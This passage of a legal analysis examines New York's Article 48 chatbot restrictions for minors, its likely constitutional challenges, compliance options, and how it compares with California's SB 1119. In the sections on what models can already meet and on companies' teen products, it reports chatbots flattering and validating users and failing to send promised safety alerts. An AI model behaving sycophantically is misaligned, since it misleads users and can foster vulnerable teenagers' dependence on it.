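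The company's own free-speech claim is harder to assess. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the link to human choices may weaken when AI makes the decisions. Developers choose a chatbot's general manner, but sycophancy often arises without anyone choosing it, so a company can't easily call it its own message. The lack of choice also makes it harder for the state to call sycophancy a "design feature".

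### Content or product design

If the output is protected speech, the outcome depends heavily on which test a court applies. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message is "content-based" and normally has to pass strict scrutiny. Under that test, which few laws pass, the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Rules aimed at something other than content usually face intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier to satisfy.

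New York's best argument is that Article 48 regulates how a product behaves, and a California ruling gives this some support. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976, which bars platforms from giving minors personalized feeds without parental consent. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reasoning that such a feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. A platform promotes a cat video because its software predicts that someone will watch it, not because the company likes its content. EPIC similarly objects that companies offer no evidence when they compare black-box algorithms to a newspaper's editorial judgment.

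That reasoning doesn't apply well to most of Article 48. SB 976 restricts how a platform selects and ranks posts, but not the posts themselves, whereas New York restricts the words of a reply. Someone has to read the reply to know whether it contains an opinion or flattery, which is a strong sign that the rule is content-based. Calling the words a design feature can't settle the matter, because a legislature couldn't ban sad endings in novels by calling them a design feature.

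The strongest precedent against New York's law is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that minors have substantial speech rights and that a state can't create new categories of forbidden speech for them. It also dismissed California's research because the studies showed only that violent games correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. New York's evidence has much the same weakness, since most of the studies of teenagers can't show that chatbots caused harm, and the better experiments tested adults.

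The state can reply that a villain in a video game doesn't remember a girl's parents' divorce or tell her that it missed her. A judge could reasonably see a commercial product posing as a child's friend as something different from a violent story. I​t would be a new distinction, though, and the twelve categories don't all depend on it equally:

| Category | Nearest decided case or rule | Exposure on free-speech grounds |
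|---|---|---|
| (l) Sexual content | *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which upheld a ban on selling sexual magazines to minors | Low |
| (g) Deception about being a machine | States may ban misleading commercial speech | Low |
| (i) Suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and drugs | *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (Minnesota, 2014) | Low for "facilitate", higher for "endorsement" |
| (a), (b) Claims to be human or a friend | The rule on misleading speech if the user may believe the claim, *Brown* if she asked for a story | Moderate |
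| (e), (j) Emotional questions and encouraging secrecy | *Brown*, though the state can argue that it is preventing manipulation | Moderate |
| (f) Memory of personal matters | *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) | Moderate |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | *Brown* | High |
| (c) Personal opinions | *Brown* | Highest |

More than fifty years of precedent support category (l), but even this rule is open to challenge. Laws that keep sexual material from minors usually exempt works with serious literary or scientific value for them, and (l) does not. A challenge over a graphic passage in an assigned novel could therefore succeed while leaving the ban on sexual role-play intact.

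In *Melchert-Dinkel*, Minnesota's highest court heard the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it, which can apply to speech. By that reasoning, "facilitate" may be the easiest verb in category (i) to defend. New York could also argue that it needs more leeway to protect children than Minnesota needed for a law covering everyone.

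*Sorrell* could support a challenge to the memory rule, category (f), even though the rule looks like an ordinary privacy measure. Vermont had barred drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing, and the Supreme Court treated this limit on using information as a limit on speech. New York has a better case than Vermont did because category (f) applies to every operator, whatever the chatbot would have used the information to say, while Vermont's law singled out particular speakers and a particular purpose.

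The ban on opinions is the most vulnerable to challenge because it applies even when a user asks for one. If a 17-year-old who will vote next year asks a chatbot for its view of the Electoral College, the chatbot can't frame its answer as an opinion. Political opinion is at the center of what the First Amendment protects. Category (a) is also an obvious less restrictive alternative, since it already stops the chatbot from claiming the feelings that might make its opinion seem like a friend's.

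### What *Paxton* allows for age checks

Adults have a separate free-speech objection because they must pass an age check to use the restricted features. New York's best precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a June 2025 case in which the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

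The majority reasoned that Texas may keep this material from children and may therefore ask for proof of age. It considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

*Paxton* upheld Texas's age checks on pornography sites, which carry sexual material that the state may withhold from minors. An adult who wants sexual role-play from a chatbot is in nearly the same position as a visitor to one of those sites, but an adult who wants it to remember his diabetes medication is not. To rely on *Paxton*, New York would first have to establish that it may withhold opinions, compliments and useful memories from a 17-year-old. If it did, *Paxton* would support checking ages;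 otherwise, the checks would burden adults in order to enforce an invalid restriction.

New York could answer that the burden is light, since an adult who refuses the age check loses only the features listed in the law. Critics who object to the check on privacy grounds would disagree.

Some courts have recently allowed age limits outside pornography. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Ohio and three other states, ruled in favor of Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts critical of such laws, connect the decision to *Paxton* and warn that age checks are spreading. The Supreme Court had earlier let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). That order is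 weaker support for age limits than it appears, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed to leave Mississippi's law in force for the time being but wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

Neither decision binds courts in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. The SAFE for Kids suit is a better guide to what would happen there, but there appears to have been no ruling in it by early December. NetChoice argues that the act interferes with how platforms arrange speech and burdens adults' privacy. The state answers that the act addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms, and that parents may allow both. James couldn't make the argument about parents in defense of Article 48, which has no parental consent provision. A judge could see parental consent as a less restrictive alternative.

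NetChoice's other New York case is less relevant to Article 48, which requires no message. In that case, NetChoice argues that warning labels force companies to speak for the state, and cites a similar Colorado measure that a court has already blocked, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Article 47 does require a reminder that a chatbot isn't human, but this is a plain fact, and courts accept factual disclosures more readily than warnings about disputed harms.

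### Whether operators can know what is forbidden

Constitutional due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it prohibits and to limit arbitrary enforcement. Courts accept less precision in civil rules for businesses but demand more when a rule restricts speech. Article 48 is a civil rule for businesses that also restricts speech, and it imposes heavy penalties without requiring intent.

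The undefined words "flattery" and "personal opinions" are the obvious targets for a vagueness challenge. The Business Council called the rule on opinions vague in its memo against an earlier version of the bill, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the uncertainty could complicate enforcement. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two television networks because the regulator hadn't warned them that a fleeting expletive or a moment of nudity would count. An operator penalized for a single "Great question!" could similarly argue that it had no warning the phrase would count as flattery.

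James could reduce the risk by publishing rules with examples before she brings a case, and by choosing defendants whose conduct the law clearly covers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that such defendants can't object that a law might be vague for others. The seller of a virtual girlfriend for 14-year-olds would therefore be a poor challenger. A nonprofit whose algebra tutor praises correct answers would be a much better one, and a trade group would probably choose a challenger like that.

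The age-check standard could also be challenged as vague. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports NetChoice's complaint that Vermont requires "proportionate" age assurance without clearly defining it or protecting companies that choose one method over another. New York's temporary requirement of a "reasonable" method is open to the same objection. That objection should lose most of its force on January 25, when the detailed Article 45 rules are due to take effect.

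### Section 230, the executive order and Congress

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Internet companies most often cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. For example, people usually can't sue Facebook over a neighbor's post.

A chatbot's operator would have trouble relying on Section 230, which doesn't protect a company that helped create the content, even in part. ChatGPT's replies, for example, come from OpenAI's own model. OpenAI could argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. But at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect AI-generated poetry. Character.AI has a slightly better argument because users write many of its character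 descriptions, but the company's model still generates the replies.

Companies' behavior in court also suggests that they don't expect Section 230 to protect them. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment in the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit over false statements its AI allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck. If Section 230 plainly covered AI output, Google should have been able to get the suit dismissed easily.

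In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told other agencies to look for ways to discourage such laws, including by withholding some broadband money. The order is more a political threat than a legal one, because a president can't cancel a state statute by order. The task force would still need a legal ground to sue, such as free speech or interstate commerce.

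The order directed White House officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but not otherwise lawful state protections for children. That exemption applies only to the proposal for Congress, so it doesn't prevent the task force from suing over Article 48. However, an administration that says it favors protecting children might prefer to challenge other laws.

The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI alter truthful answers. This argument is a poor fit for Article 48, because much of the list forbids chatbots from saying false things, such as that they are lonely. Anthropic might have the best complaint, if it believes that an honest answer about machine consciousness has to include some doubt.

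Congress doesn't appear to have passed anything that displaces New York's law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would let victims of chatbot harms sue developers under product liability law. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, has to start again. For now, as *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) puts it, states have the power to restrict who can use AI and what it can do.

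Some or all of Article 48 would become unenforceable if Congress later set a single national standard for chatbots and expressly barred states from adding to it. If Congress set only a minimum standard, New York could probably keep its stricter list.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce. A federal judge relied on this rule in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997) to block a New York law against sending indecent material to minors online, partly because the law would have controlled communications between people in other states. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning in 2003 against a Vermont law.

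Websites in those cases had little ability to tell where their visitors were. Operators can now usually estimate a user's location, and section 1805 in the New York State Senate's text excludes users outside the state.

A company might still remove flattery everywhere because running two versions of a model is expensive, and then argue that New York's law had changed its product in other states, such as Ohio. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a comparable argument and upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Article 48 also treats New York and out-of-state companies alike. Interstate commerce therefore looks like one of the weakest grounds for a challenge.

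### What would survive a partial defeat

A court is unlikely to strike down the whole article in a single challenge. *Moody* requires someone challenging an entire law on free-speech grounds to weigh its unconstitutional applications against its lawful ones, and New York's bans on sexual content and on helping children harm themselves have many lawful applications.

Section 2 of the act contains a severability clause, which directs courts to strike only the invalid "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part" and leave the rest. New York courts also ask whether the legislature would have wanted the remainder on its own. For the list of features, that question is easy to answer because the sponsors split the list into separate categories in May. If a court struck the ban on opinions, a chatbot could tell a teenager "I think the ending drags" but still couldn't say that the ending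 made it cry.

Striking down the age check in section 1801(1)(b) would weaken the law far more. Only the duty toward known minors would remain, as in California's SB 243, and an operator that never asked users' ages could largely ignore the list.

A judge could also uphold the age check for sexual content, where *Paxton* supports it, but block it for features such as opinions and flattery. This partial loss seems more likely than the state losing the age check entirely.

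A preliminary order blocking the law might not protect every company. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges generally can't issue preliminary orders that protect people who aren't part of the case. If the trade group NetChoice won an order, it would cover members such as Google and Meta, but a small companion-app company outside the group would have to keep following the law or file its own lawsuit.

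## November and December 2026: what operators must change by January 1

An operator that changes nothing will probably break Article 48 on January 1 even if all its users are adults, because it will be giving them listed features without having checked their ages. Article 48 leaves the method of compliance to the operator, which has four realistic choices:

| Choice | What users in New York get | Main cost |
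|---|---|---|
| Remove the features for everyone | One restricted chatbot | Adults lose personal memory, opinions and any simulated companion |
| Offer the features after an age check | The restricted chatbot, or the full one after passing | Paying for checks and losing adults who refuse them |
| Add a separate mode for minors | A version designed for teenagers, besides the other two | Building and testing another version at every update |
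| Withdraw | No chatbot, either for minors or for anyone | Lost customers, and students without a useful tool |

Removing the features is practical for a bank's chatbot or an algebra tutor, which needs few of them, but it would leave a companion company with little to sell. Even makers of ordinary assistants may hesitate because, as Brinsa points out, many product teams have treated simulated emotions, flattery and personal opinions as selling points.

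For a companion company, checking ages is probably much cheaper than removing the restricted features for everyone. Suppose an app has 20,000 New York subscribers who each pay $10 a month, or $2.4 million a year. If the app dropped its romantic mode and half of them left, it would lose $1.2 million a year. If it instead checked everyone at a dollar each and a fifth refused and left, the first-year cost would be $500,000. A company whose assistant has a million free users, few of whom want a simulated friend, might reasonably choose to remove the features instead.

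In New York, the restricted version has to be the default for users whose age has not been checked. A separate mode only for users the operator believes are minors is not enough, because everyone else would still get the full version without an age check. A third version is worth building only if teenagers need something different from what adults whose age has not been checked get, such as parental controls.

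An operator that closes its chatbot to minors must still check ages if it offers adults the listed features. Leaving New York would remove that requirement, and a small company with 200 users in the state might find that cheapest. The Business Council predicted that an earlier version of the bill would effectively shut minors out of increasingly essential tools. That is more likely to happen through many small companies leaving the state than through a decision by OpenAI or Google.

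### Building the restricted version

Operators can easily switch off saved notes, but old conversations are harder to handle. When a user reopens an old chat and types a new message, the software usually sends the model the earlier messages too. To comply, the operator would have to leave out the personal messages and any chatbot replies that repeated them.

The simplest solution is to make old chats read-only and close every session after twelve hours. A student could still copy her essay draft into a new chat. To spare her that step, an operator could use a program to separate personal messages from ordinary ones, but it would then depend on the program to classify a message like "Dad's at it again" as personal.

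The easiest way to change the chatbot's manner is to rewrite its hidden instructions. These could direct the model to describe itself as software, give assessments without "I think", and ask about feelings only when the user has raised them. An operator can write such instructions in a day and apply them only to restricted accounts. The model follows them less reliably when a user argues against them or when a conversation gets very long.

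Training changes the model's behavior more thoroughly. For example, it can teach the model to say "That was a good decision" instead of "I'm so proud of you". The developer can put this training in an add-on that runs only for restricted accounts, so that unrestricted accounts get the same replies as before. But training can overcorrect. A model trained hard against flattery may become reluctant to praise good work, and one trained to avoid talk of feelings may answer a distressed child coldly.

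The operator can also add a classifier, a second program that scores each draft reply before the user sees it. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day to restricted accounts and 1% of them break a rule. A classifier that catches 95% of those 10,000 replies misses 500. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of the acceptable replies, that is 19,800 a day, about twice as many as the 9,500 bad ones it catches. The chatbot has to rewrite every blocked reply, which costs money. Users will also notice a delay, because most chatbots display a reply as the model writes it, and the software would now have to hold the text back.

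An operator that limits these changes to New York also has to recheck each user's location during a conversation.

Testing has to cover whole conversations. A second model can simulate a lonely 14-year-old for a hundred messages while a grading program counts violations near the beginning and end. The sample also has to be large. If 30,000 randomly chosen replies contain no violations, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. At a million replies a day, there could still be up to 100 violations daily.

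### Which bans models can already meet

Sexual content looks like one of the more manageable categories. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers, and found that it continued to refuse explicit sexual role-play.

Sycophancy is much harder to prevent. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Ordinary conversations should produce fewer, but even a small fraction of 6% would be a lot of replies under a law that bans flattery outright.

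Once a conversation has gone wrong, models often continue in the same way. In December 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which its newer models took over conversations where older ones had been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic described a tradeoff between warmth and sycophancy, and New York now requires every operator to settle roughly the same tradeoff in favor of less sycophancy.

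Human-like behavior also tends to appear late in a conversation. In a 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues tested four leading models in conversations with simulated users, looking for 14 human-like behaviors. All four models showed empathy and validated the user. Most of the behaviors first appeared only after several exchanges, so an operator that tested only single questions would have missed them.

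Developers can improve quickly when they choose a specific target. In October 2025, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI set that standard itself, and a reply that meets it could still include "I'm glad you told me", which New York may forbid.

These tests covered models that the companies have since replaced, and none used New York's categories. Newer models probably do better. The pattern is still plausible, because developers have filtered sexual content for years, but nobody has agreed on how much praise is too much. Training can remove "I think" from most replies, but the ban on opinions may still be difficult, because a model that must never present anything as its own view will often sound evasive when a student asks for one.

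### What companies already do for minors

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, while it faced multiple lawsuits over harm to young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The version is for users aged 13 to 17 and has stronger protections for chats involving suicide, self-harm, romance or sex, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). OpenAI also promised to alert parents about dangerous chats, add a study mode that parents can control, and make ChatGPT act less like a "friend."

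In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, no alert arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The institute found that some protections had become worse in the new mode, and it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five key areas, and *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the guardrails don't work as promised.

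The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which helped write Article 48, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary measures fail. But the group had been willing to work with OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, the two jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, then dropped it after other child-safety groups criticized it, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

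Less friend-like behavior is close to New York's goal, but Article 48 requires operators to withhold the listed features, not just reduce them. The law also covers adults who haven't passed an age check, whereas ChatGPT for Teens is only for teenagers. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any change specific to New York.

Replika, like Anthropic, restricts its consumer app to adults. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly for lacking effective age checks, which shows why New York doesn't accept an adults-only policy by itself.

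Character.AI and Meta closed their most companion-like products to teenagers. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it offered them Stories, guided fiction in which the reader chooses what happens next. Stories is much closer to the storytelling Article 48 allows, though a character who tells the reader "I missed you" could still violate category (a). In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers kept access to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which Article 48 also covers.

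Google lets teenagers use Gemini with extra filters, and younger children can use it with a parent's permission. In 2025 the company said it had safeguards against conversations that resemble a real relationship. xAI added a Kids Mode to its chatbot Grok, but Common Sense Media reported in January 2026 that the mode did not work.

### California's law of September 2026

A national operator must also prepare for California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports that it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) shows that a parallel Assembly bill went to the inactive file on August 30 at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119.

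The two states' laws overlap a great deal but differ in their standards, as the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) makes clear:

| | New York's Article 48 | California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027, for most duties |
| Duty | Don't provide the features | Take reasonable measures to prevent the behavior |
| Flattery | Any | Only excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context |
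| Personal opinions | Forbidden | No rule |
| Memory | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions | Off by default, but a parent can turn it on |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Risk assessments | None | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audits | None | First due by 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years |
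| Penalties | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Lawsuits by families | None | Yes, for actual harm |

California's wording on flattery is easier to follow. A tutoring chatbot can safely call a good proof elegant there, but in New York its operator can't be sure a court would allow it. An earlier version of SB 1119 also restricted "excessively sycophantic" replies, which it defined by their effect on a child's autonomy. The enacted version dropped that restriction and mentions only praise and flattery, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that agrees with everything a child says without complimenting her.

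California's law also has two exceptions that New York's lacks. Its definition of memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety, so a chatbot may use what a child said yesterday about wanting to die. California's law also allows age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect. A company whose safety system for California uses a child's earlier disclosures may have to switch part of it off for New York.

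Parents have a much larger role under SB 1119. They can relax the default limits and block access for a child under 16. CalMatters reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text allows an operator to respond to a credible and imminent threat by connecting the child directly to a crisis line instead. If the operator knows that a child has seriously harmed himself because of the conversations, it must try to notify a parent.

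California identifies children mainly through an age signal from the phone's operating system or the app store, though an operator can skip this step by applying the child protections to everyone. The 2025 law that created the signal based it on the age an account holder enters when setting up the device. New York's temporary standard accepts a user's own statement of age only when the user claims to be a minor. In New York, operators can therefore use such a signal to identify a teenager, but not to unlock features for an adult.

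As written, SB 1119 may leave California's children with less protection for six months. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the break reminders, and sets no later date for that deletion to take effect. California laws normally take effect on the following January 1, but the replacement duties begin on July 1. The suicide protocol for all users continues.

The audits will take even longer, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from them until 2032. This exempts most small companion apps, though some may need an audit more than Google does.

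CalMatters reports that OpenAI supported California's bill, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Its support is less surprising because legislators built on the ballot measure OpenAI had helped propose. Large companies are also well placed to document their reasonable measures.

An operator could build a single restricted version for both states, with New York's list of banned features and California's time limits and parental controls. That would save engineering work, but a 17-year-old in Brooklyn would face a two-hour daily limit that New York law doesn't require. Separate versions would avoid this but require more testing, and the number of versions could grow, since LaCasse counted 12 states with chatbot safety laws as of July.
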